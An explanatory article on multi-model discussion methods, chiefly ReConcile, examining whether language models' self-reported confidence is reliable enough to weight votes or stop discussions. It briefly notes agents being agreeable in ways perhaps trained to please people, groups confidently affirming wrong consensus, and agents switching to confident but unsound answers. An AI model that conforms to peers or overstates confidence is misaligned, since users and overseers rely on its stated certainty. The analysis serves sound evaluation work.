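# Confidence estimates in multi-model discussion: ReConcile and the reliability of stopping thresholds

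## Groups of language models answering one question

Multi-agent discussion is a way of getting an answer from several language models instead of one. A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a text. Each model answers the question, reads the others' answers and reasons, and then keeps or changes its own answer. Many papers call this multi-agent debate, though no model has to take a side. Often the models also report how confident they are, and a system can use those numbers to weight their votes or to decide when to stop. *RECONCILE* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) combines models from three companies, uses confidence in the vote, and ends the discussion when all the models agree. Other systems stop once confidence reaches a set level, called a confidence threshold. This saves money, because every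 extra round means running every model again on a longer text, but it relies on the reported confidence reflecting how likely the answer is to be correct.

### Sampling and voting

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. Each draw affects the ones after it, so two runs of the same model on the same question can reason differently and reach different answers. Three copies of one model can therefore disagree purely by chance. Each participant in a discussion is usually called an agent, whether it is a copy of the same model or a different model.

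Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, put this randomness to use without any discussion at all. They had a model reason its way through a question 40 times, threw the reasoning away and kept the most common final answer. If the runs give answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the chosen answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

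which is a majority vote written out: count how many runs ended in each answer and take the one with the highest count. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The explanation Wang and colleagues offer is that sound reasoning tends to arrive at the same number by whatever route, while mistakes lead to all sorts of numbers.

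*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right on only 30 percent of its runs, yet voting still finds the right answer, provided the wrong runs are spread over different answers. They can't be on a yes/no question, which has only one wrong answer. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already favours, so three independent runs of a model that is right 70 percent of the time produce a correct majority 78 percent of the time. With a model that is right 30 percent of the time, the figure falls to 22 percent, and adding runs pushes it towards zero.

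The obvious remedy is to use different models. Chen and colleagues argue that copies of one model share its biases and knowledge gaps, and that models from different families can correct each other. This is only partly true, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company overlapped more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder to assemble a diverse group from the best models available.

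When models make the same mistakes, they can outvote a model that has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3 percent of a benchmark's legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. But the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so a model with the right answer was often outvoted. Voting ignores the reasons for each answer, and in those cases the minority may well have had the better reasons.

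### Discussion in rounds

In a discussion, models also share the reasons for their answers. The basic procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) and is simple enough to run by hand in a few browser windows.

1. Each agent gets the question on its own and writes an answer with its reasoning. This is round 0.
2. For each agent, the software pastes the other agents' full responses into a new prompt and asks for an updated response that treats them as advice.
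3. Each agent writes a new response. Once all have done so, round 1 is over, and the software can repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new responses for as many rounds as it likes.

(Du and colleagues number the independent answers as round 1, so their round counts are one higher than those here.) The agents exchange only text, so the method works with any model a person can prompt.

In one of their examples, two agents count the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One agent got this immediately. The other set up the wrong equation, tried some values and settled on 225. After reading the correct solution, it changed its answer to 560, because it now counted the rubies correctly but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds. It reached 595 after one more round. An agent that reads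 a correct argument may therefore adopt only part of it, and a discussion that stops a round early can end with its answer only partly corrected.

Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three copies of an early ChatGPT model and two rounds, using a hundred questions each for arithmetic and GSM8K.

| Method | Arithmetic, % correct | GSM8K, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 77.0 ± 4.2 |
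| One agent criticising its own answer | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 4.3 |
| Majority vote, no discussion | 69.0 ± 4.6 | 81.0 ± 3.9 |
| Discussion | 81.8 ± 2.3 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |

Discussion's gain over voting is large on arithmetic, but on GSM8K it is four points, about the size of the error bars. Discussion also had the advantage of more computation, since every agent writes at least twice. The models date from 2023, and the problems are not hard for any current model. Although the table is good evidence that discussion can beat a vote, it can't reliably show how much discussion would add today.

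The findings about the agents' behavior are more useful for a stopping rule. The agents usually converged on a single answer, and Du and colleagues describe them as fairly agreeable, perhaps because their makers had trained them to please people. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer discussions and better final answers. On arithmetic, extra rounds stopped helping after about the fourth.

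Sometimes every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one. In one problem, a computer restart interrupts a 200 GB download. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard 100, and both left out the time needed to repeat part of the download. After receiving Bard's solution, ChatGPT gave the correct answer of 160. Groups also settled on wrong answers, and the agents then confidently affirmed that these were correct and matched everyone else's.

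### Where a confidence score comes from

There are three common ways to attach a number to an agent's answer.

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one, which gives self-reported confidence. The prompt can request a percentage or offer a scale. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model receives the question and its own earlier answer, then must choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1), without explanation. The model generates this report as it does any other text, and nothing forces it to match how often the model is right. When Du and colleagues asked their agents directly, the agents reported high confidence in each answer, even on facts where copies of the model contradicted one another.

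Token probabilities are the second source of confidence estimates. The model computes a probability for each token it writes, so software can look up the one for the final answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of how agents change their answers in discussion, records this score next to the self-reported one. The software reads the answer token's log probability $\ell$ and converts it to a probability, $e^{\ell}$. Because the model writes the answer after its reasoning, this probability takes the reasoning as given. If the reasoning supports "yes", the model will give "yes" a high probability whether or not the reasoning is sound.

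Weighting votes by the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues weighted each of PaLM's 40 votes this way, adjusting for length, and got 74.1 percent on GSM8K, compared with 74.4 percent when votes were counted equally. The model had assigned nearly the same probability to all its solutions, whether correct or incorrect.

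The third source is agreement among repeated samples. If one agent is run ten times and eight runs answer "yes", its confidence in "yes" is 0.8. This is the majority vote again, with the winning answer's share of the votes used as a score. The score measures how consistent a model is, so a model with a firm misconception scores high. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), drawing *k* samples takes *k* times as much computation as a single answer, while the other two methods take about as much as one answer. Ten samples from each of three agents come to thirty responses per round.

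Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the model on its own servers and users see only what its interface returns. Of the three methods, self-report and sampling work with any model because they need only its text, as Lin and colleagues point out. Token probabilities are available only if the company provides them, and companies have been withdrawing them. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI instructs developers not to request token probabilities unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow but some other models in the family still do. Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum where they had gone, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that the 3.X models no longer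 return them and that this was intended. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds the same trend across closed models generally, but *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a tool for auditing models, lists DeepSeek and xAI alongside OpenAI as providers that return token probabilities.

Sampling is also restricted, but less so. Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, and OpenAI has developers remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on. A user can still ask the same question ten times but can't adjust how much the answers vary. Someone building a discussion among leading closed models will therefore mostly use self-reported confidence, as Chen and colleagues did in 2023.

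### One question, two rounds

In an invented example, three agents get the question "Is 1,003 a prime number?", and each reports a confidence between 0 and 1. The correct answer is no, because 17 × 59 = 1,003.

| Agent | Round 0 | Round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (0.90). None of the primes up to 13 divides it. | No (0.95). 17 × 59 does make 1,003, and 13 was too early to stop. |
| B | Yes (0.80). It is odd, doesn't end in 5, and its digits add up to 4. | No (0.90). The multiplication is correct. |
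| C | No (0.70). 17 × 59 = 1,003. | No (0.95). Neither of the other agents tried 17. |

In round 0 a majority vote gives the wrong answer, "yes", and weighting the votes by confidence makes that answer look more certain, with 1.70 for "yes" and 0.70 for "no". The only agent with a proof is the least confident of the three. A system that stops as soon as any agent reaches 0.90 would return the wrong answer here. If it instead waited for all three to agree, it would go on to round 1 and get the right answer.

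But the discussion could also have failed. Suppose C had read the other two models' more confident answers, rejected its own multiplication as wrong, and switched to "yes". All three would then agree in round 1, quite possibly with confidence of 0.90 or above, and the system that waits for agreement would stop on the wrong answer. Someone who saw only the final answers and confidence scores could not tell this discussion from the successful one.

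### The argument for a confidence threshold

Why would anyone trust a threshold, then? The case for one rests on four premises.

1. Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Agents have to report higher numbers when they are right than when they are wrong. An agent that reports 0.9 on every question and is right on nine questions in ten is perfectly honest on average, and its number is useless for deciding where to stop.

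2. Confidence still separates them after discussion. A number from round 0 reflects one agent's own work on the question. By round 1 the agent has read the other answers and perhaps their confidence scores too, and its own number may have risen only because it has company.

3. Several confident agents are stronger evidence than one. This matters for any rule that averages confidence over the group or waits for every agent to pass the threshold. If the agents err independently, three at 0.9 are much better than one. If they share a misconception, the second and third add very little.

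4. Continuing would not have corrected the answer. Even a threshold that picks out mostly right answers will let some wrong ones through, and another round might have repaired those, as it did for the download problem. Another round can also talk a group out of a right answer, so what counts is the balance between the two.

One premise can fail while the others hold. An agent's confidence might be quite informative in round 0 but no longer informative after one exchange. A group can also pass the first three tests and still stop one round too soon.

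## How ReConcile works and what its experiments found

In ReConcile, which Chen and colleagues published at the ACL conference in 2024, the agents see one another's answers, reasons and confidence scores. They also see examples of explanations that corrected another agent's mistake. Confidence determines the weight of each agent's vote but not when the discussion ends, so ReConcile's results can support a stopping threshold based on confidence only indirectly, by showing whether the scores were informative.

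### From first answers to discussion

Each agent first answers alone. Its prompt contains the question and instructions to reason step by step and give a confidence between 0.0 and 1.0 that the answer is correct. The agent returns an answer, an explanation and a confidence estimate. If all the agents give the same answer, ReConcile stops without any discussion.

Otherwise the software writes a new prompt for each agent, with the previous round's responses grouped by answer. Each group starts with the number of agents that gave that answer, such as two for "yes" and one for "no", followed by their explanations and confidence scores. Each agent has to review these solutions, state which points of view it agrees or disagrees with and why, and answer again with reasons and a new confidence score. This can happen up to three times. All the agents work from the previous round's responses, so none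 has the advantage of answering last.

A single prompt therefore shows an agent in the minority that it is outnumbered, how sure the others are, and what their reasons are. If the agent then changes its answer, the transcript doesn't show which of these caused the change.

### Choosing the convincing samples

The prompts also contain what Chen and colleagues call convincing samples. Each has a question, its correct answer and an explanation written by a person. The researchers select these samples separately for each agent.

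1. Ask the agent a question from a dataset that comes with correct answers and human explanations.
2. If the agent gets it right, discard the question.
3. If the agent gets it wrong, show it the human explanation and ask again.
4. If the agent now answers correctly, keep the question, answer and explanation as a convincing sample for that agent. Four of these are enough.

In one sample, Bard was asked whether slime lilies belong to a different scientific family from asparagus. It answered "yes", because it placed slime lilies in the family Araceae. Given the human explanation that slime lilies are albuca plants, which belong to the same family as asparagus, Bard changed its answer to "no". This sample then goes into the prompts of the other two agents, ChatGPT and Claude 2, to show them what sort of explanation changes Bard's answers. Each of the three agents gets eight samples, four for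 each of the other two.

Two results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the convincing samples do more than show models how to answer such questions. When Claude 2 was given eight of them on its own, it scored 74.0 percent on StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes/no questions that require several facts, compared with 73.7 percent without any examples. And when random human explanations replaced the convincing samples in ReConcile, accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 79.0 to 75.0 percent, close to the 74.5 percent it reached with no samples. But in a debate among copies of ChatGPT, accuracy was 69.5 percent with convincing samples and 68.7 percent with random ones, an oddly small difference if selecting for persuasiveness is what matters.

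Selecting convincing samples also requires labelled questions with written explanations, which many tasks don't have. Chen and colleagues had none for their date-understanding benchmark, so they ran ReConcile without convincing samples there, and it still produced their largest gain.

### The weighted vote

After every round the software computes a team answer. Let $a_i^{(r)}$ be agent $i$'s answer in round $r$ and $p_i^{(r)}$ the confidence it reports. The team answer is

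$$\hat{a}^{(r)} = \arg\max_a \sum_i f\big(p_i^{(r)}\big)\,\mathbb{1}\big(a_i^{(r)} = a\big).$$

This is the majority vote, except that each vote counts for $f(p)$ instead of 1. The function $f$ is a fixed table that replaces each reported confidence $p$ with a recalibrated value.

| Reported confidence | Weight in the vote |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to under 0.9 | 0.5 |
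| above 0.6 to under 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or below | 0.1 |

Chen and colleagues introduced the table because language models' confidence scores are almost always high, which makes the raw scores nearly useless as weights. An agent at 0.95 has only about 1.3 times the raw confidence of an agent at 0.75, but the table gives it 2.7 times the weight. The rescaled scores also have a lower calibration error, which is the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

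Suppose three agents disagree on a yes/no question.

| Agent | Answer | Reported confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | No | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| C | No | 0.75 | 0.3 |

A majority vote gives "no", two to one. Adding up the raw confidence scores also gives "no", by 1.60 to 1.00. With the table, "yes" wins by 1.0 to 0.8, but small changes in confidence would alter this result. If C's confidence had been 0.80 instead of 0.75, the vote would have been tied, and if B's had been 0.90 instead of 0.85, "no" would have won by 1.1 to 1.0.

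When votes are weighted by raw confidence, one agent can hardly ever outvote two that agree. Even if it reports 1.0, the other two would have to average less than 0.5, and models seldom report numbers that low. The table makes such reversals much easier. For example, one agent at 0.95 outvotes two at 0.75. This helps if the very confident agent is usually the one that is right. In round 0 of the prime-number example, the table would have made things worse by raising the wrong answer's share of the total weight from 71 to 81 percent.

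The weights are the same for every agent and every task. Chen and colleagues chose them by comparing a few candidates rather than deriving them from how often each agent is right. They decided against training a model to do the recalibration because that would have required many labelled examples.

### When the discussion stops

ReConcile ends the discussion as soon as all the agents give the same answer, or when it reaches the round limit. Three agents that agree will end it even if each has a confidence of only 0.4, but if two agents agree at 1.0 and a third disagrees at 0.3, the discussion continues if any rounds remain.

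When the agents are unanimous, their answer wins the weighted vote whatever their confidence scores are. The weights can therefore affect the final result only on questions where the agents still disagree at the round limit. This is easy to miss because Chen and colleagues describe the weighted vote as taking place once the agents have converged.

Unanimity keeps most discussions short. Chen and colleagues put the maximum at nine model calls per question, and only 12 percent of the GSM8K problems and 9 percent of the date questions needed that many. (Nine calls are enough for three agents to give their first answers and go through two more rounds. A third round would bring the total to twelve.)

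### Results with the models of 2023

The three main agents were ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5), Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Chen and colleagues tested them on seven benchmarks covering commonsense, mathematics, logic and judging whether one text follows from another. To save money, they mostly used 100 questions per benchmark, and they ran each experiment at least three times on the same questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the benchmarks.

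| Method | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA (algebra) | Date understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 alone, the best of the three agents | 73.7 | 66.7 | 79.3 | 60.3 | 78.7 |
| Best debate among three copies of one agent | 71.3 | 68.3 | 83.0 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
| Vote over nine ChatGPT samples | 74.7 | 73.3 | 85.7 | 62.7 | 70.3 |
| ReConcile | 79.0 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 66.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4 alone | 75.6 | 73.3 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 89.0 |

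ReConcile did better than any of its members on all five benchmarks, and three weaker models together beat GPT-4 on the two commonsense ones. The paper's headline improvement of up to 11.4 points is on the date questions, relative to a debate among three copies of Claude 2. That debate did worse than a single Claude 2, and ReConcile's gain over the single model was 8.0 points, which is still large. On GSM8K the vote over nine ChatGPT samples did slightly better than ReConcile, and on algebra ReConcile was less than a point ahead of debate.

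The paper's votes over repeated samples use only ChatGPT. A vote over several samples from each of the three models would have been a stronger comparison, because it would have kept the mixture of models and removed only the discussion.

The most reliable results come from the full test sets of two benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues ran as a check. ReConcile scored 78.4 percent on StrategyQA, compared with 72.7 for Claude 2 and 71.4 for debate. On date understanding, it scored 84.5 percent, compared with 77.9 for Claude 2 and 72.4 for debate. These scores are close to those on the 100-question samples, so the overall improvement was probably not due to which questions were sampled.

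Other combinations of agents improved too. A group that included GPT-4 reached 87.7 percent on StrategyQA, 12.1 points above GPT-4 alone, though debate among three copies of a single model reached 83.7. GPT-4, Claude 2 and DeepSeekMath, a small model specialised in mathematics, together solved 58.3 percent of the problems in MATH, a harder benchmark. DeepSeekMath alone solved 50.5 percent and GPT-4 alone 44.0. Mixing models should help most in cases like this, where the strongest general model in the group is not the best at the task.

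All of these models are long out of date. The results show what discussion did for models that got a quarter of StrategyQA questions wrong, but they are a poor guide to how much it would help current models.

### What each part contributed

Chen and colleagues removed parts of ReConcile one at a time and reran it on StrategyQA to find out which parts mattered. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

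| Version | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Full ReConcile | 79.0 ± 1.6 |
| Without confidence | 77.7 ± 1.3 |
| Without grouping the answers | 76.7 ± 2.5 |
| Without convincing samples | 74.5 ± 1.7 |
| With three copies of ChatGPT | 72.2 ± 2.1 |

Confidence made the smallest difference, 1.3 points, which is less than the spread between runs of the full method. With three runs of each version, random variation between runs alone would give this difference a standard error of about 1.2 points.

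The small number of questions adds more uncertainty, and the ± figures don't include it, because every run used the same 100 questions. For an accuracy of 79 percent, the standard error from drawing 100 questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{100}} \approx 0.041,$$

or about 4 points. Comparing two versions on the same questions is more precise than this suggests, because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. What remains are the questions on which only one version is right. If there were ten of those, the standard error of the difference would be about $\sqrt{10}/100$, or 3.2 points. With only four it would still be 2 points. So the experiment can't tell whether confidence helped at all. It may have been worth several points, or nothing.

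Removing confidence also changed two things at once. The agents no longer saw one another's scores during the discussion, and a majority vote replaced the weighted vote at the end. In a separate comparison that changed only the vote, the majority vote got 77.1 percent, no better than the 77.7 percent when confidence was also left out of the discussion. These figures suggest, if anything, that any benefit from confidence came through the vote.

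The 6.8-point drop with three copies of ChatGPT is better evidence that something important was missing, but it isn't clear that this was diversity. On this benchmark, ChatGPT alone scored 67.3 percent, the lowest of the three models, compared with 69.3 for Bard and 73.7 for Claude 2. Replacing the other two with copies of ChatGPT therefore made the group less able as well as less diverse. Running the same procedure with three copies of Claude 2 would have been a useful control.

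Chen and colleagues also measured diversity by scoring how similar the agents' first explanations were in wording and meaning. The group of different models gave the least similar explanations (0.874) and had the highest accuracy. Three separate ChatGPT responses were less similar than three paraphrases of a single response (0.910 against 0.940), but both versions reached 72.2 percent accuracy. Perhaps the added variety didn't help because all the explanations drew on the same knowledge.

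### Confidence in the vote

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of combining the agents' answers into a team answer on StrategyQA. Taking the most confident agent's answer gave an accuracy of 74.7 ± 2.1 percent, compared with 77.1 ± 1.3 percent for a majority vote and 79.0 ± 0.5 percent for the weighted vote. The statistical objections to the 1.3-point difference also apply to the weighted vote's 1.9-point lead over the majority vote.

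The result for the most confident agent is more relevant to a stopping threshold, because a system that stops when any one agent's confidence passes 0.9 relies on that agent's estimate in much the same way. Choosing the most confident agent's answer was the worst of the three rules, and majority voting did better.

They also tried other weights for the five levels of confidence. The accuracy figures are again percentages.

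| Weights, from highest confidence to lowest | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 (the ones they chose) | 79 | 85 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 77 | 84 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 79 | 83 |
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 78 | 82 |
| 1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.0 | 77 | 83 |
| Raw confidence | 78 | 84 |
| Majority vote | 76 | 83 |

The scores in each column are all within three questions of one another, and the chosen table of weights beats raw confidence by only one question on each benchmark. When seven similar rules are tried on 100 questions, one will come out ahead by luck alone, so this lead is weak evidence that the chosen weights work best, though Chen and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. Both benchmarks are also used in the main results, so picking the rule that scored best on them may have inflated those results slightly. The comparison does support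 the view that the exact weights don't matter much.

At least one other team used ReConcile without the table. *BAMO at SemEval-2024 Task 9* (2024), an entry in a brain-teaser competition, ran the procedure for two rounds with Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 and Claude, then added up the raw confidence behind each of four options. With four options, three agents can each give a different answer, in which case a majority vote has no winner and the most confident agent's answer wins. The team also warned that a much weaker model's reasoning and confidence scores can make the others' answers worse, so it chose three models with similar initial accuracy.

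Better support for weighting votes by confidence comes from outside multi-agent discussion. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that sampled one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, 16 times on each question in eight classification tasks. In one version, the model described itself as very confident, moderately confident or uncertain, and its votes were weighted 3, 2 or 1 accordingly. In another, it gave a confidence score from 0 to 10. Both methods did better than a majority vote, and the numeric score did best. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model's confidence had some value for ranking its answers, but not that the numbers were accurate. It recommends testing the weights on the task at hand before relying on them. Sixteen independent samples also provide far more information for a weighted vote than three agents that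 have just read one another's answers.

### Accuracy by round

Chen and colleagues recorded how accurate each agent and the team were after every round on StrategyQA, in percent.

| Round | ChatGPT | Bard | Claude 2 | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| 1 | 71.3 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 77.0 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| 3 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 78.7 |

(ChatGPT and Bard start higher than they scored alone, probably because their first prompt already contained convincing samples.)

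Voting without discussion got the team to 74.3 percent, barely above Claude 2. Two rounds of discussion added 4.7 points, so on this benchmark most of the improvement came from discussion rather than from pooling three opinions. Bard gained 6 points in the first round, while ChatGPT's score hardly changed until the second. The third round made no real difference.

The bottom row conflicts with the paper's finding that the agents had reached consensus on every question by round 3. If all three agents had given the same answer to every question, the four numbers in that row would be equal. Possibly the agents continued their discussion after agreeing, in order to produce this table, and some then changed their answers. In that case, agreement was less stable than is assumed when it is used as a stopping rule. If instead the agents still disagreed on some questions, the weighted vote could still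 affect the result, and the claim of full consensus is too strong.

The same problem affects the comparison of voting rules, because the three rules could give different results only while the agents disagreed. The weighted vote scored 79.0 ± 0.5 percent, the same as the team's result after round 2, so the comparison probably used the answers from that round. If it did, choosing the most confident agent's answer to each question was less accurate (74.7 percent) than always choosing the same agent's answer, whichever agent that was.

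Chen and colleagues also found that, on questions where the agents had disagreed at first, accuracy rose as more questions reached consensus. But both numbers go up from one round to the next, and they would do so even if the agreed answers were no more reliable than the disputed ones. Trusting agreement as a signal to stop would require knowing how often the agents were right when they had just agreed. Team accuracy was just under 79 percent and nearly all discussions ended in agreement, so a fair number of those agreements must have been wrong.

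### More confidence from worse reasoning

Chen and colleagues compared the agents' first answers with and without the convincing samples in the prompt. The samples had the side effect of making the agents more confident and their explanations less tentative, which matters for any method that relies on confidence. Chen and colleagues present the change as an improvement, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise.

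The question was whether ten gallons of seawater could crush a six-year-old, and the expected answer was "yes". Without the samples, Bard calculated that the water weighs about 82 pounds, roughly twice as much as the child. It answered "yes" with a confidence of 0.7, adding that the outcome would depend on factors such as the shape of the container. With the samples, Bard compared the volume of the water with that of a human body, which it put at 60 liters, far more than the volume of a six-year-old. It concluded that the child would probably drown and again answered "yes", with a confidence of 0.95.

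The second explanation doesn't answer the question, because drowning is different from being crushed. The first was at least about weight, and its caution was reasonable. In the weighted vote, the worse explanation would have counted for 0.8 and the better one for 0.3, and only the worse one would have passed a confidence threshold of 0.9. Both answers happened to be correct, so a benchmark score wouldn't show the problem.

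In another example, Claude 2's confidence stayed at 0.9 when it should have dropped. Asked whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan, the model first gave the sea's average depth as 1,752 meters. With the samples in its prompt, it gave the average as 3,742 meters, which is actually the sea's greatest depth. Mount Fuji is 3,776 meters high, so the error reduced the margin from 2,024 meters to 34.

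Chen and colleagues picked these few cases as illustrations, and the answers come from round 0, before the agents saw each other's opinions. Still, the cases show that changing the prompt can raise an agent's confidence without improving its reasoning. A threshold chosen for one version of a prompt may therefore be too low for the next.

### Tests with newer models

The closest thing to a replication is in *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used ReConcile as a baseline for a new method. Its agents were four small open models, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Phi-4. Each answered three times, once alone and twice after reading the others' responses. *Reasoning Consensus* compared this with a majority vote over twelve independent answers, three from each model, which the original ReConcile paper had not done. It ran both methods three times on 1,619 questions.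 The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | ReConcile |
|---|---|---|
| SARA (tax law) | 85.9 | 84.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| MedBullets (clinical cases) | 67.7 | 72.6 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 66.7 | 69.5 |
| MuSR, object placements | 52.0 | 46.5 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 85.4 | 85.7 |
| All questions | 69.0 | 69.5 |

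Discussion raised the average score by half a point and used about twice as many tokens. ReConcile scored higher on five of the seven benchmarks, but the size and direction of the effect varied. Scores rose by almost 5 points on clinical cases and fell by 5.5 on the object-placement stories, where Parulekar and colleagues suspect that the agents converged on a shared error. Someone choosing between the two methods would therefore have to test them on questions like their own.

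This version differed slightly from the original ReConcile. Its prompts contained no convincing samples and listed the agents' answers one after another instead of grouping them. In the original experiments, leaving out the samples had lowered the score by 4.5 points. The full method might have done better, but it would have required collecting samples for every benchmark.

Results from medicine are less favorable. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, compared ReConcile with a single model in 24 combinations of model and medical dataset, nearly all with 100 questions. ReConcile did better in 10, worse in 12 and the same in 2. In total, it got two fewer of the 2,395 questions right than the single models did.

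The results depended a good deal on the model. With GPT-5.2, ReConcile never did better than the model alone and did worse on five of the six datasets, by 3.7 points on average. On questions about biomedical abstracts, accuracy fell from 77 to 68 percent. With the Qwen models, which were weaker on most of the datasets, ReConcile did better on five of the six, by 3.5 points on average. A weaker model starts with more wrong answers that discussion can correct and fewer right ones that it can overturn. However, the study lists every result under a single underlying model, so each group seems to have consisted of copies of the same model. If so, the groups lacked the mixture of models that Chen and colleagues consider the most important part of the method.

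*MedAgentBoard*, an earlier benchmark from Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), did run ReConcile with three different models: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and Qwen-VL-Max, which handles images as well as text. Each dataset had 200 questions. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, ReConcile got 78.0 percent right. DeepSeek-V3 alone got 87.3 percent when asked to reason step by step, and 89.9 percent with a vote over several such answers. On questions about biomedical abstracts, ReConcile got 77.9 percent and DeepSeek-V3 alone, reasoning step by step, got 83.3 percent.

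ReConcile scored nine points below DeepSeek-V3, one of its own members, which is a bad result for a method that should let the strongest agent persuade the others. The two Qwen models may have been weaker on these questions and outvoted DeepSeek-V3 or talked it out of correct answers, as the brain-teaser team had warned could happen. But on all three of the benchmark's tasks that involved predicting deaths and readmissions from patient records, the same three agents ranked patients by risk somewhat better than DeepSeek-V3 did alone. Conventional models trained on such records did much better than either the group or DeepSeek-V3.

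Chen, who led the work on ReConcile, has since worked on a method without discussion. In *Skill-Based Mixture-of-Experts*, Chen, Yun and colleagues (2025) start with a pool of 16 small models and identify the skills each question requires, such as algebra or probability. They choose three models with good records on those skills, and another model combines the three answers into one. Across four benchmarks, this scored an average of 8.15 points higher than the best competing method. ReConcile was one of the competing methods. It used the three strongest models for each benchmark and made nine model calls per question, while the new method made four. Part of the advantage must come from choosing different models for each question. But Chen, Yun and colleagues also report that a well-chosen model for combining the answers performs about as well as several rounds of discussion, with much less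 computation.

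## When confidence is calibrated and when it separates right from wrong

The first premise behind a confidence threshold is that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Most research on language models' confidence focuses on calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. A model can have either property without the other, and a stopping rule depends on discrimination.

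### Two agents with the same accuracy

In an invented example, two agents answer the same 20 questions and each gets 15 right. Agent A reports a confidence of 0.75 every time. Agent B reports 0.95 on ten questions and gets all of them right. It reports 0.85 on the other ten and gets five right.

Write $c$ for the reported confidence and $Y$ for the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent is calibrated if

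$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every confidence level $p$ that it uses. Agent A uses only one level, 0.75, and is right 75 percent of the time, so its calibration is perfect. Agent B is a little too cautious at 0.95 and far too confident at 0.85.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into a single number. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence $\bar p_b$ and accuracy $\bar y_b$ in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

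$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert.$$

Agent A's ECE is 0. Agent B's is half of 0.05 plus half of 0.35, or 0.20. If all of B's answers went into one bin, B's ECE would be 0.15, because its average confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.75. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method looks best.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome,

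$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - Y_i)^2,$$

so lower is better. A right answer at 0.95 costs 0.0025 and a wrong one costs 0.9025. Agent A's score is 0.1875, and so is agent B's.

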